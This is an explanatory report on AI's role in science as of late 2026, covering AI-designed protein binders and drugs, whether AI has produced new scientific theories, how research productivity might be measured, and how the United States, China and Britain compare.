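| What produced the shapes | Specialised programs that Claude ran | GPT-6.2 |
| What produced the sequences | Specialised programs that Claude ran | Specialised models |
| Targets with usable measurements | 15 | 5 |
| Designs tested | 1,320 | 322 |
| Designs that bound | 354 (26.8%) | 35 (10.9%) |
| Targets with at least one binder | 14 | 5 |

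Anthropic's test was unusually careful. It paid two outside companies, Adaptyv Bio in Switzerland and Twist Bioscience in California, to make and measure the designs. Neither knew which model had produced a design or how Claude had ranked it. The companies also tested proteins already known to bind, where they had working ones. On some plates, they checked whether the designs stuck to an unrelated protein.

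The results ranged from 72 binders out of 90 designs for one target to none out of 90 for another, so any overall percentage depends heavily on which targets a company picks. However, four of OpenAI's five targets were also on Anthropic's list, and more than half of Claude's designs bound on two of those four. Easier targets probably don't explain the whole gap. For now, a general model seems to get better results by using specialised tools than by doing the design work itself.

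Claude's designs can be roughly compared with people's, because Adaptyv Bio has run open design competitions on six of the same targets. In one competition, 9 of 245 entries bound to the target, compared with 28 of Claude's 90 designs. Adaptyv says that Claude surpassed the hit rates of all its competitions, but Anthropic claims a higher rate on only four of the six targets in its own paper. The more modest claim is safer. The competitions had different rules, and Claude's reading list included reports or results from four of them.

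A molecule that binds to its target may still fail as a medicine because it has no useful effect, provokes the immune system or breaks down too quickly in the blood. Nobody has determined the structure of any of Claude's designs attached to its target, so exactly where they attach is still a prediction. The tools are open source, which helps small laboratories but could also help people with harmful aims.

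### Rentosertib, the best test so far

Rentosertib is a pill for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. Patients typically live about two to four years after diagnosis, and existing medicines slow the damage but don't reverse it. Insilico Medicine used one AI system to identify the protein TNIK as a promising target and another to design a molecule that blocks it. Many other companies use AI only to find molecules for targets that biologists already know.

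New medicines normally go through three phases of trials. Phase 1 mainly tests safety in a small number of people, phase 2 tests for the right dose and early signs of benefit, and phase 3 tests the benefit in a larger group.

The phase 2a trial, published in 2025, included 71 patients at 22 sites in China. The researchers randomly assigned them to a placebo or one of three dosing schedules for 12 weeks, and neither patients nor doctors knew who was receiving which treatment. The trial mainly tested safety. Side effects were about as common with the drug as with the placebo, according to AJMC's *AI-Derived Therapy for IPF Shows Potential in Phase 2a Trial* (2025).

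The researchers also measured how much air patients could breathe out after a full breath. Insilico Medicine (2026) reports that this amount rose by an average of 98.4 mL among patients who took 60 mg once a day and fell by an average of 20.3 mL in the placebo group, a difference of 118.7 mL.

This is promising, because patients with the disease normally get worse. But with 71 people in four groups, each average comes from only about 18 patients, and a few unusual results could move it a lot. The company also chose to highlight the 60 mg figure from three dosing schedules, and picking out one group tends to exaggerate a drug's effect when groups are small. Twelve weeks is short for a disease that develops over years.

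The Phase 3 trial should show much more clearly whether rentosertib works. Insilico announced the trial on 7 July 2026 and plans to give 320 patients either rentosertib or a placebo for 52 weeks. The trial can't finish before the summer of 2027, and will probably take longer because hospitals have to recruit the patients first.

Insilico's chief executive, Alex Zhavoronkov, told reporters that rentosertib will be "the first and only of its kind" if it outperforms existing treatment and changes the course of the disease (Proffitt, 2026, *Insilico Medicine Launches Phase III Trial for AI-Developed Drug*). A trial against a placebo can show that rentosertib helps, but can't directly show that it works better than an approved drug.

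### Isomorphic Labs and the wait for an approval

Isomorphic Labs, the London company that grew out of AlphaFold, has much more money than Insilico but had not announced a human trial by early December 2026. It signed agreements with the drug makers Novartis and Eli Lilly in 2024. It is also designing its own medicines, mainly for cancer and immune diseases, and Fortune (2025) reports that it hopes to license them to other companies after early trials.

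The trials are late. Demis Hassabis said in 2024 that they would begin by the end of 2025. In April 2026 the company's president, Max Jaderberg, said it was "gearing up to go into the clinic", and the expected date had moved to the end of 2026, according to the news summary site AgentScout (2026). A year's delay is common in drug development and is weak evidence about whether the medicines will work.

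Isomorphic Labs (2026) says that its drug design engine predicts how molecules fit together more accurately than AlphaFold 3. Its drug company partners seem interested but cautious. Dubach (2026), a personal blog, puts the headline value of Isomorphic's deals at more than $4 billion, of which $82.5 million, or about 2%, was paid upfront and the rest depends on results.

In August 2026, Xinhua cited a Boston Consulting Group report that companies had spent tens of billions of dollars on AI for medicines without a single approval. That claim depends partly on what counts as an AI-designed medicine, because chemists have used software to design drugs for decades. The lack of approvals is also less damning than it sounds, because a molecule that an AI designed in 2021 could easily still be in trials.

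Success rates in trials say more. Dubach reports that 80–90% of AI-designed drugs pass phase 1, compared with 40–65% historically, but that about 40% pass phase 2, the same as other drugs. Taking the middle of each range, the chance of getting through both phases would be:

- AI-designed drugs: 85% × 40% = 34%
- other drugs: 52.5% × 40% = 21%

If these figures hold up, they suggest that AI is already useful for designing molecules the body tolerates but is no better than people at choosing targets that matter in a disease. That would make sense, since chemists have plenty of data on which molecules are toxic, while biologists still don't understand what causes many diseases. But few AI-designed drugs are in trials, so one or two good years could change the phase 2 figure.

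### Why making and testing is the slow step

A-Lab attempted 57 compounds in 17 days. At that pace, it would need about 310 years to attempt the 380,000 crystals that GNoME called stable:

380,000 / 57 × 17 days ≈ 113,000 days

A hundred such laboratories could do it in about three years, but that would be a waste, since most of the crystals probably have no use. Each one that looks useful would then need further tests and a method for making it in a factory.

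Medicines take even longer. Insilico says it finds a molecule ready for safety studies in 12 to 18 months, compared with 2.5 to 4 years by traditional methods, and makes only 60 to 200 molecules per project. But AI cannot shorten a 52-week trial, and more than a year passed between the publication of rentosertib's phase 2a results and the launch of phase 3.

More laboratories would ease the bottleneck, and the American and Chinese programmes and many start-ups plan to build them. Better predictions would also ease it, because fewer candidates would need testing. Results from protein design show that this second approach can work. Across Claude's main design runs, 28% of all designs bound their targets, compared with 49% of those it ranked first. Testing only the first-ranked designs would have taken a thirtieth of the laboratory work and still found a binder for 12 of the 14 targets that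 had one.

There isn't yet such a good ranking for crystals, as A-Lab's results show. Better calculations might help. Hatem Helal, the founder of Potential Sciences, told the Cabinet Office that AI for drug discovery has learned almost everything it can from existing experiments, and that the laws of physics can be used to generate new data. He may be right about how molecules fit together, but calculations help less when a powder doesn't react.

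The United States looks best placed to run automated experiments. It has A-Lab, Polybot, Ginkgo and several well-funded start-ups, and its laboratories appear to have published more experimental results from automated systems than Chinese or British ones.

China is probably better placed to turn a new material into a product. Goodrich notes that China overtook the United States as the largest producer of materials science research in 2018, and it has battery makers such as CATL that could test a promising compound in a real cell. It can also run large drug trials, as rentosertib shows. Britain has excellent instruments, including the Diamond Light Source, but much less manufacturing.

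How much a country needs its own laboratories and factories depends on the product. Anthropic had no protein laboratory, so it paid companies in Switzerland and California to measure its designs. Small proteins are easy to order by post, but a new battery material or alloy needs months of trial production, which is much easier for a country that already has the factories.

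## Has AI produced a new scientific theory?

By early December 2026, AI had not produced a new scientific theory that specialists accept. It had found new formulas in theoretical physics and proposed biological explanations that held up in laboratory tests, but these all fitted within theories people had already developed. Researchers disagree about whether AI will soon produce a new theory or whether today's models are the wrong kind of system to do so.

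### What makes something a theory

A theory introduces concepts, uses them to explain known facts, and predicts unknown ones. Planetary motion illustrates how a theory differs from a prediction, a fitted formula and a theorem.

Saying where Mars will be next Tuesday is a prediction. Kepler's third law is a formula fitted to data. It says that *T*²/*r*³ is the same for every planet, where *T* is the time the planet takes to go round the Sun and *r* is its average distance from it. Newton's theory adds a new concept, a force of gravity between any two masses. For a circular orbit, this force must equal the force that keeps the planet moving in a circle:

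*GMm*/*r*² = *m*(2π/*T*)²*r*, so *T*²/*r*³ = 4π²/(*GM*)

Here *M* is the Sun's mass, *m* is the planet's mass and *G* is a constant. The planet's mass cancels out, which explains why Kepler's ratio is the same for every planet. The equation also makes the new prediction that the ratio for Jupiter's moons should depend on Jupiter's mass, so astronomers can calculate that mass from the moons' orbits.

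The step from the first equation to the second is a theorem, so it would be valid even if gravity worked differently. The mathematical proofs of 2026 are also valid however nature behaves, which is why they don't count as scientific theories.

*Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?* (Shalyt, Regev and colleagues, 2026) sorts discoveries in physics into new solutions, new equations or laws, and new mathematical frameworks. It gives examples of AI finding the first two and puts a question mark under the third. Its standard for a framework is very high, since it classes even the Standard Model of particle physics as a new law. But none of its AI examples meets the easier definition above either.

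Shalyt and colleagues point out that AI has moved away from theory. Early programs such as BACON looked for equations, while AlphaFold and the weather model GraphCast make excellent predictions without producing equations. They attribute this shift to human incentives and practical choices, so the lack of AI theories may partly reflect what developers have tried to build.

### New formulas in physics

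OpenAI's best-known result in theoretical physics concerns gluons, the particles that carry the force holding atomic nuclei together. Physicists use a number called a scattering amplitude to calculate how likely a particular collision is. According to textbooks, one type of amplitude was zero in the simplest approximation. In early 2026, physicists from Harvard, Cambridge and elsewhere, working with OpenAI, showed that it isn't zero when the particles' momenta line up in a special way.

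The physicists had worked out the answer by hand for up to six gluons, but the expressions were getting very long. GPT-5.2 Pro simplified them, spotted a pattern and guessed a formula for any number of gluons. An internal OpenAI model then proved it, and the physicists checked the proof. No experiment could test the formula directly, because the special arrangement requires complex-valued momenta or a spacetime with two dimensions of time. The formula is new, but it follows from the existing theory of gluons.

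A Google team used Gemini Deep Think in a similar way to find exact formulas for the gravitational waves that cosmic strings would give off. Their system checked its candidate formulas against numerical calculations. Cosmic strings are hypothetical defects in space that nobody has observed, so no experiment has tested these formulas either.

AI has also found formulas directly from data. Shalyt and colleagues give the example of a candidate formula that uses the mass of nearby cosmic structures to predict how concentrated dark matter is. Such a formula is more like Kepler's laws, which described the planets' orbits, than Newton's theory of gravity, which explained them.

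Chinese researchers have gone further towards getting programs to form their own concepts. Forming a concept such as mass is an important part of making a theory. AI-Newton, from Peking University, took simulated data from mechanics experiments, defined quantities for itself and recovered Newton's second law and the law of gravitation. *Discover physical concepts and equations with machine learning* (2024) describes another system that looks for concepts and equations from the history of physics, and reports that it found theories consistent with those in textbooks. But both systems rediscovered known physics, using examples that people had picked knowing there was a simple law to find.

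### Hypotheses that laboratories tested

Biology has better examples of AI ideas that experiments support. The most famous comes partly from Britain, where José Penadés and his colleagues at Imperial College London had spent about ten years studying pieces of DNA that spread between bacteria. These pieces build their own protein shells but need a tail from a virus to get into a cell. It was puzzling that the same pieces had reached so many species, since each virus usually infects only a few.

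The team had already found the answer in the laboratory but had not published it. They gave Google's AI co-scientist a short introduction to the problem, and within two days its top-ranked hypothesis matched their finding that the pieces use tails from many different viruses.

The co-scientist had access to a 2023 paper by the same team that already described the pieces of DNA taking tails from viruses in the same cell. The system still had to infer that the pieces could also pick up tails outside the cell. That inference is useful, and the unpublished experiments are good evidence that it was correct. But the scientists had asked the question, and the answer uses concepts biologists already had to explain how one kind of DNA spreads.

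In a study of liver scarring at Stanford, the co-scientist proposed three kinds of drug target among the proteins that control which genes are active. Researchers then tested existing drugs on small pieces of human liver tissue grown in the laboratory, and drugs for two of the three kinds reduced scarring. Because the experiments came after the prediction, this is stronger evidence than matching an unpublished result, though it doesn't yet show that the drugs help patients.

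Agents that run whole studies have produced results of a similar size. Robin identified ripasudil, a glaucoma eye drop, as a possible treatment for a common cause of blindness, and people then tested it on cells. Its successor, Kosmos, reads papers and analyses data for hours at a time. Scientists who checked its reports judged about 79% of the statements accurate. That may be accurate enough for a list of leads, but a theory with one in five statements wrong would not be much use.

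### The orbit experiment

In principle, a model trained only to predict might learn the theory behind its data if it predicts well enough. Vafa, Chang and colleagues tested this on planetary motion in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025).

Researchers simulated 10 million solar systems using Newton's laws and trained a transformer, the type of network behind language models, to predict where each planet would go next. The model had 109 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards. It predicted very well: one step ahead, its mean squared error was about 6,000 times smaller than that of a baseline that assumed the planet stayed still.

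The researchers then trained the model a little further to predict the force on each planet. Its predictions were poor, though the task should have been easy for a model that had learned something like Newton's theory, because the force depends only on the two masses and the distance between them. The researchers then used a program that searches for formulas to describe the model's predictions in five samples of solar systems, and it found a different law for each sample. One was *F* ∝ cos(cos(2.19*m*₁)), which doesn't depend on distance.

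The method was sound. When Vafa and colleagues gave a simple model the true masses, positions and velocities, the same program recovered Newton's law from that model's predictions in all five samples. The transformer seems to have learned shortcuts that work for orbits but fail on other questions about the same planets.

A later study found that the failure depended partly on how the researchers had set up the model. Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, made three changes:

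1. They gave the model positions as ordinary numbers. The original had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins, and at the start of training the model had no way of knowing that neighbouring bins were close together.
2. They added random noise to the positions during training, so that the model learned to recover from its own small errors.
3. They let it see only the last two positions instead of a long history.

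The third change made the biggest difference to which theory appeared. Two positions are enough in Newton's theory, because over a short time Δ*t*:

next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + (force/mass) × Δ*t*²

When the model is given only two past positions, it can't fit an ellipse to them, so it has to compute something like the force. The researchers found that this version represented the force almost exactly. A version given 100 positions instead represented the dimensions of the ellipse, as Kepler might have done. It predicted better over long periods, so a developer who cared only about accuracy would have chosen it.

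The result is encouraging for small models, but Liu and colleagues knew which theory they wanted and chose the restriction to suit it. The model never produced an equation, and the researchers found the force only because they knew to look for it. They also measured what the network stored, whereas the first team tested whether its model could apply what it had learned to a new task.

Neither study provides much evidence about the frontier models of late 2026, though Vafa and colleagues did run a small test on OpenAI's o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They gave each model a planet's path in five solar systems and the strength of the force at 10 of 450 points, without saying that the numbers were forces, and asked it to fill in the rest. Most of the answers were poor. Current models are much stronger and might well pass. But Newton's law appears many times in their training data, so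 passing would show that they recognised it, which is much easier than discovering it.

### Could a model from 1911 discover general relativity?

Demis Hassabis has proposed getting round this problem by training an AI only on knowledge from 1911 or earlier and seeing whether it can arrive at general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915, according to Asia Business Daily's *DeepMind CEO*. General relativity explains gravity as the curvature of space and time. Hassabis would take success as a sign of artificial general intelligence, AI with the full range of human mental abilities.

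Nobody has publicly reported a model that passes Hassabis's test. One difficulty is keeping anything from after 1911 out of the training data, because one good physics textbook from after that date would ruin the test. Later text can get in through, for example, a modern introduction to an old book. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) checks several historical models with questions about 2,344 events between 1700 and 2025. The models mostly seem to lack information about events after their cutoff dates, but according to the paper, one of its two measures can't rule out leaks.

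The models are also weak, because they have much less old text to learn from. GPT-1900 learned from 22 billion tokens of text from before 1900, less than a hundredth of the scientific data that went into China's Intern-S1. GPT-1900 scored 23.9% on the harder part of a set of school science questions, about what it would get by guessing. The larger *talkie* has 13 billion parameters and learned from 260 billion tokens, according to *Introducing talkie*, but its texts run to the end of 1930, so they can include general relativity.

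GPT-1900 seems to be the closest anyone has come to running such a test. *GPT-1900 Contradiction RL v6*, a description of one version, says the developer used reinforcement learning to train the model to reason about results that 19th-century physics couldn't explain, such as the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal. Choosing those results for the model gives away part of the answer, because a physicist in 1900 had many unexplained results to choose from and didn't know which ones would overturn physics. The results it was given also point towards quantum theory, not general relativity.

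In *LLMs can't jump*, Zahavy (2026) argues that even a much better model would fail to produce a new scientific theory. He works at Google DeepMind, where some colleagues are more optimistic. When Einstein began, Newton's theory of gravity had only one known error, a small drift in Mercury's orbit, and astronomers blamed that on an undiscovered planet. A system that improves by reducing its prediction errors would have had almost nothing to fix. Einstein started from the idea that acceleration feels like gravity and worked out what would follow if the two were equivalent.

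Zahavy thinks a current model could plausibly derive general relativity if someone supplied Einstein's assumptions. It might even have saved Einstein time. In 1913, he and the mathematician Marcel Grossmann nearly had the right equations, but rejected them because they wrongly thought the equations contradicted Newton's in weak gravity. Correcting the mistake took two more years. But Zahavy says language models are "structurally incapable" of inventing the assumptions themselves. He suggests giving AI a realistic simulated world in which to try thought experiments.

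He argues convincingly that fitting data would not have been enough, but he hasn't shown that this is all language models can do. He accepts that a model could notice the conflict between Newton's absolute time and the constant speed of light in the equations of electromagnetism, which was a large part of what led Einstein to special relativity. Reinforcement learning also rewards models for reasoning their way to an answer, and nobody knows the limits of that approach.

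### Can AI pose important questions?

After the proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026, several mathematicians argued that finding good problems is still a human job. Shing-Tung Yau, a Fields medallist at Tsinghua University in Beijing, told China Youth Daily that machines solve problems far better than they pose them, and that the questions they now ask are not important. His Tsinghua colleague Xu Wenqiang told Science and Technology Daily that he had not seen AI produce an idea as original as Riemann's, such as using complex analysis, the calculus of complex numbers, to study the primes.

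James Maynard of Oxford, another Fields medallist, told the same newspaper that AI had run only the last short stretch of a long race.

Some people who build AI for science expect this to change. Goodrich quotes Google's Pushmeet Kohli, who wrote after tests in biomedicine that AI will help by "surfacing salient questions before anyone thinks to ask them". Zhou Dongzhan of the Shanghai AI Laboratory, who has described building a research agent, says that a human scientist's basic value lies in discovering and defining problems. Neither remark is strong evidence, since Kohli is forecasting and Zhou is partly expressing a hope.

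The best measurements so far cover a related skill, research taste, which *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) defines as picking interesting problems, designing experiments and interpreting the results. The benchmark supplies the problems, so it tests only the last two abilities. It has eight AI research tasks, such as choosing training data for a language model. The model being tested decides what to try and a separate AI writes the code, so programming skill has little effect on the result.

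The researchers compared each model with the best attempt by a human expert, using 24 experts. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient with computing time, so it would typically need about 17 hours on one chip to match what the expert achieved in 40. The uncertainty is wide, from 1.15 to 4.37 times. The efficiency of the best models has doubled about every three months since December 2025.

So models can now make good decisions about which experiment to run next. Two other results suggest caution about applying this to science in general:

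- **Unclear goals.** In four tasks, the researchers hid the rule for scoring answers, which is closer to ordinary research. The efficiency of an earlier model, Opus 5.0, fell from 1.12 times the expert's to 0.54. With only four tasks the drop could be chance, and the experts had not faced this harder version.
- **Judging results.** The strongest human experts first measured how much results varied by luck, then ignored improvements smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check.

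Jaffe and Sherburn also had an AI classify 540 of the models' final submissions by originality. None contained a component that was new to the literature, nor did about 1,600 other experiments from the most successful runs. This seems to support Xu, but the human experts' submissions contained no new components either. Most people and most of the better runs combined known methods, probably because that was the best way to get a high score in the time available.

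Yau is probably right about the questions AI produces today, since he and his colleagues are well placed to judge and nobody has pointed to a clear counterexample. His stronger claim, that AI cannot pose central questions, has much less support. Programs have proposed mathematical conjectures for decades, including Graffiti in graph theory and the Ramanujan Machine in number theory, so the doubt is about whether such conjectures matter. Companies have mostly asked their models to solve famous problems, which gives the models little chance to propose their own. Riemann is also a very high standard, because hardly any mathematician has asked a question as good as his.

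A direct test would be to have models and scientists each propose questions in the same field, hide who wrote which, and see after several years which ones led to useful work. It would take that long because even experts often can't tell at first which questions will be important.

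## Has AI made science more productive?

AI has almost certainly made mathematics more productive, but nobody has shown that it has made science as a whole more productive. Scientists who use AI publish more and are cited more, and the number of papers is rising fast, but neither fact shows that the same people and money now produce more discoveries. The United States aims to double its research productivity in ten years, but the documents that launched the effort don't explain how to measure it.

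### How would anyone measure a doubling?

The target of doubling the "productivity and impact" of American science and engineering comes from the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Launches Historic Genesis Mission to Drive AI-Powered Scientific Revolution*. The White House order that began the mission, *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025), promises only to "multiply the return on taxpayer investment" in research.

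In June 2026 Darío Gil, who directs the Genesis Mission, applied its goal of doubling R&D productivity within a decade to the country's whole "trillion dollar-a-year R&D engine", according to Nextgov's *Energy expects Genesis Mission will double R&D productivity in coming decade* (2026). The Energy Department's Office of Science spends about $8.2 billion a year, less than 1% of that. Even if American research became twice as productive, it would be hard to tell how much the mission had contributed.

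According to Zhang, the measures Gil gave Congress in December 2025 were computing capacity, the size of datasets and their readiness for AI, the models' ability to solve problems, and scientists' adoption of the models. All of these could double without scientists making any more discoveries.

The president's order comes closer to measuring results. It requires a yearly report to the president, the first due by 24 November 2026, covering "measurable scientific advances, publications, and prototype technologies". Publications are the easiest of these to count, but they may not measure productivity well. The department brought together more than 400 people from universities and research charities in February 2026, and those who discussed productivity strongly agreed that papers and citations are poor measures of it.

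The Department of Energy's *Summaries of Participant Breakout Sessions* (2026) lists measures that participants would prefer, including the time from a discovery to its practical effects, the number of results that industry takes up, and progress on the mission's own challenges. Participants also wanted scientists to get credit for failed experiments that produce useful data. The department published these ideas without adopting any of them. The time from discovery to practical effects would be an awkward measure for a ten-year target, since participants put the usual delay at about 20 years.

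Some of the mission's challenges have specific targets. IFP notes that one aims to deliver nuclear reactors twice as fast and cut their operating costs by more than half. But a cheaper reactor, a new theory of dark matter and a better grid model have no common unit, so they can't be added up to show whether scientific productivity has doubled.

### Are ideas getting harder to find?

Economists usually define research productivity as a ratio:

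research productivity = growth rate of output / research effort

The output can be anything that research improves, such as a crop's yield or a country's income. If 1,000 researchers raise a crop's yield by 2% a year, and a generation later it takes 2,000 researchers to get the same 2%, research productivity has halved.

Bloom, Jones and colleagues calculated this ratio for a range of industries, products and firms in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), and found it falling sharply everywhere they looked. Their best-known example is Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of components on a computer chip. Keeping it going now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Chips kept improving at about the same rate, so research productivity fell to about an eighteenth of its earlier level in a little over four decades, halving about every ten years.

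The American target is therefore harder than it sounds. If productivity in a field would otherwise halve over the next decade, doubling it means raising it to four times the level it would have reached. Stopping the decline would be a large achievement, but it would count as no progress toward the target.

Other economists doubt that ideas are getting harder to find. In *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026) counted patents and found that American firms now get more of them for each unit of research. The link between a firm's patents and its growth in output per worker has also stayed fairly steady for four decades. The part of that growth not explained by patents has declined.

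A Census Bureau working paper, *The Rising Returns to R&D* (2025), reports that the returns to research in American manufacturing rose sharply between 1976 and 2018. It suggests that inventions now raise a firm's productivity more but that rivals make them obsolete sooner.

Patent counts and growth are both imperfect measures of scientific productivity. Companies sometimes file patents to block competitors, so more patents don't necessarily mean more ideas. Growth can slow for reasons unrelated to research, such as firms being slow to adopt existing technology.

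The dispute affects how much AI could help growth. *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth*, from the Economic Innovation Group (EIG), an American think tank, explains that if each researcher is achieving less, a vast number of AI researchers is the right remedy. But if there are plenty of ideas and something else stops them from producing growth, AI could double the supply of ideas and growth might barely change.

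### What 41 million papers show

The most detailed evidence about AI itself comes from Hao, Xu and colleagues in *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists’ impact but contract science’s focus* (*Nature*, January 2026). They analyzed 41.3 million papers from 1980 to 2025 in biology, medicine, chemistry, physics, materials science and geology. They excluded mathematics and computer science to study scientists who use AI, not those who develop it.

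A language model called BERT used each paper's title and abstract to classify whether the research had used AI. The team trained it on papers from AI journals and conferences, then had 12 experts label 1,320 papers, with three experts reading each one, without seeing BERT's classifications. BERT's F1-score was 0.875 out of a possible 1. The score combines the share of flagged papers that really used AI with the share of AI papers that BERT identified. BERT flagged 310,957 papers, or 0.75% of those it classified.

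Scientists who used AI published 3.02 times more papers a year and received 4.84 times more citations than those who didn't. Junior scientists who used AI took an average of 7.3 years to lead their first project, compared with 8.7 years for the others. AI papers also had smaller teams, mostly because they had fewer junior members (two on average, compared with nearly three).

For science as a whole, the news was less good. To measure how widely research ranges, Hao and colleagues did the following:

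1. They used another model to turn each paper into a point in a space with 768 dimensions, where papers on similar topics lie close together.
2. They picked 1,000 AI papers and 1,000 other papers at random from the same field.
3. They found the centre of each group and measured the distance from there to the farthest paper.
4. They repeated this 1,000 times and compared the typical distances.

The distance is max ‖*p*ᵢ − *c*‖, where *p*ᵢ is a paper's position and *c* is the centre. It was 4.63% shorter for the AI papers. AI papers covered a narrower range in all six disciplines and in more than 70% of the over 200 subfields.

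Papers that cited the same AI paper were also 22% less likely to cite one another. The team calls these groups "lonely crowds", because many people work on a popular topic without engaging with each other's work. The crowds seem to form where data is plentiful. Funding priorities and a topic's earlier impact were almost unrelated to where they formed.

The 4.63% figure compares AI papers with other papers and doesn't mean that science has shrunk by that much since AI arrived. Fewer than one in a hundred papers are AI papers, and a cluster of new papers can add to science without replacing anything. The distance also depends on a single outlying paper in each sample, although a second measure, of how evenly the papers spread across topics, shows a difference in the same direction.

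*Does artificial intelligence advance science?* (2026) is more favourable, linking AI use to more citations and to two kinds of novelty, roughly new combinations of existing ideas and new things to study. The results depended heavily on how scientists used AI, and were high for those who adapted it to their field. Both studies could be right, because a typical AI paper may be unusual for its field even if AI papers resemble one another.

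### Did AI cause the difference?

Hao and colleagues say that they can't fully establish cause. One reason for caution is that they classed scientists as AI users if they had published a paper that used AI, which gives prolific scientists more chances to qualify. Suppose that 1% of papers, distributed at random, use AI. A scientist with three papers would have a 3% chance of being classed as an AI user, and one with 30 papers would have a 26% chance. AI users would then look far more productive than other scientists even if AI had not helped them.

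The team also compared scientists who had started their careers in similar positions, and the advantage remained, which is some evidence that AI helps. But these scientists could still differ in ambition, money and colleagues, all of which could lead them both to publish more papers and to use new tools earlier.

Most of the AI in the study is also old. The most common methods included support vector machines and principal component analysis, statistical techniques for sorting and simplifying data. Language models appear only from 2023, and the data ends in March 2025, before agents could do much research by themselves. Results for the last two years looked similar to the earlier ones, but the team calls that part of the analysis preliminary.

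The method also misses any use of AI that a paper's title and abstract don't mention. A chemist who gets a chatbot to write all her analysis code would probably count as someone who doesn't use AI. Such use is now very common, so researchers will find it increasingly hard to decide who belongs in the comparison group in future studies.

### The flood of papers

Physicists, mathematicians and computer scientists post papers on the website arXiv before peer review. Monthly submissions to the site roughly doubled in two years, to 40,363 in September 2026. On 1 October, arXiv limited each person to two submissions a month. In *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (2026), it called the limit a stopgap in response to AI and said its moderators were seeing more "thin papers of narrow scope".

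Submissions rose anyway, to a record 42,152 in October, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). A likely reason is that few people ever posted more than two papers a month. The cap stops one person from posting 20 papers, but not thousands of people from each posting one more than they used to.

By this count, the goal of doubling in ten years was met in two. But the number of papers is a poor measure, because hardly anyone believes that arXiv's readers are learning twice as much. Extra papers also take time to check, and other scientists have to find the useful ones. If AI halves the time a scientist needs to write a paper but ten colleagues each lose an hour to that paper, science as a whole may be worse off.

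### Faster steps and faster projects

Gil told Congress that AI models can be 100, 1,000 or even 10,000 times as fast as traditional systems. Such figures can be perfectly accurate for one calculation and still say little about a whole project. If AI speeds up a share *p* of the work by a factor of *s*, the whole project becomes faster by:

1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

| Share of the work that AI speeds up | Whole project if that share is 10 times as fast | Whole project if that share is 1,000 times as fast |
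|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.22 times as fast | 1.25 times as fast |
| 50% | 1.8 times as fast | 2.0 times as fast |
| 90% | 5.3 times as fast | 9.9 times as fast |

However fast AI is, it can double the speed of a project only if it takes over at least half of the work. In chemistry and medicine, making and testing things takes much of the time, so AI has to speed that up too. The neuroscientist and journalist Requarth makes a similar point in *AI won't fix a broken system*, comparing AI to extra lanes on a highway where a tollbooth is causing the jam. Participants in the Department of Energy's meeting expected human judgement and physical experiments to limit the speed of research even if AI worked perfectly.

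Still, some of the measured gains are large. GPT-5's improved recipe for making proteins produces about two thirds more protein for the same money, and Claude Opus 5.5 beat human experts at choosing AI experiments.

These results are less informative about scientists at work. The protein result covers a single process, and the Claude result compares an AI with people instead of comparing people with and without AI. The time savings that Insilico Medicine and the Chinese Academy of Sciences report are weaker evidence because both are describing their own work.

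### Problems that had been stuck for decades

The best evidence that AI can speed up discovery comes from mathematics, where research doesn't have to wait for laboratory experiments. In 2000, the Clay Mathematics Institute chose seven of the subject's hardest problems as its Millennium Prize Problems. Mathematicians solved one, the Poincaré conjecture, in the next 25 years. Work with AI then produced proofs for two more, Navier–Stokes and the Riemann hypothesis, in about ten weeks in the autumn of 2026.

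Experts had also tried and failed for decades to solve other problems that were settled in 2026, including the unit distance problem, which Erdős posed in 1946. It is very unlikely that they were about to solve all of these without AI.

Productivity also depends on cost. The computing for the Navier–Stokes result cost several million dollars. At $200,000 a year for a mathematician, $4 million would pay for 20 years of one person's work, which is cheap for a problem that generations had failed to solve. But that figure excludes what OpenAI spent on building the model and on failed attempts. Companies also tend to choose famous problems and announce their successes, so these results show what AI can do at its best, not how much it helps a typical mathematician.

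None of this progress appears in the economists' ratio yet, because a proof of the Riemann hypothesis doesn't raise anyone's income. There isn't enough evidence to assume that biology is speeding up as much as mathematics, since its best examples are a few confirmed hypotheses and a medicine still in trials.

Researchers have mostly measured papers, citations and the speed or cost of particular tasks. The claim that AI speeds up discovery is an inference from examples, and it is convincing in mathematics but still weak in most other fields. A randomised trial could test it more directly, and the Genesis Mission is well placed to run one because it turned down most of the applicants for its first awards. The department could choose by lottery among proposals that reviewers rated about equally, and five years later experts could compare the winners with the losers without knowing which was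 which. Many of the losers would use AI anyway, so the trial would measure only what the mission's extra money, computing and models had added.

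## Which country is ahead?

The United States has the strongest AI models and by far the most computing power, and its companies' models produced the largest mathematical results of 2026. China publishes more AI research, has more AI researchers and is better placed to manufacture what its laboratories discover. Britain trails both on nearly every measure but is mostly competing for a narrower goal.

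| Measure | United States | China | United Kingdom | Ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strongest general models | 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4 (September 2026) | Some months behind (December 2026) | None, unless Google DeepMind's count as British | US |
| Share of the world's new AI computing power since 2022 | 72% (October 2026) | About 10% (October 2026) | Part of the remaining 18% | US |
| Papers about AI | Fewer than China | About as many as the US, UK and EU combined (2024) | Fewer than China | China |
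| Top 1% most-cited papers that use AI in science | Behind China since 2020 | First from 2020 (data to 2022) | Not measured separately | China |
| AI researchers | Fewer than China | 30,000 (July 2025) | Far fewer than either | China |
| Automated laboratories | About $1 billion of private investment (late 2025) | No published total | £9 million in first grants, shared with datasets (April 2026) | Probably US |
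| Turning new materials into products | Less battery manufacturing than China | Top producer of materials research since 2018, with makers such as CATL | Little manufacturing | Probably China |
| Public money for AI in science | Over $5 billion committed (July 2026) | No published total | Up to £137 million for 2026–2030 (November 2025) | Unclear |

### Models and computing power

Being a few months behind matters a great deal at the current pace. In March 2026 no AI had made a major mathematical advance by itself, but by December AI had helped solve two Millennium problems.

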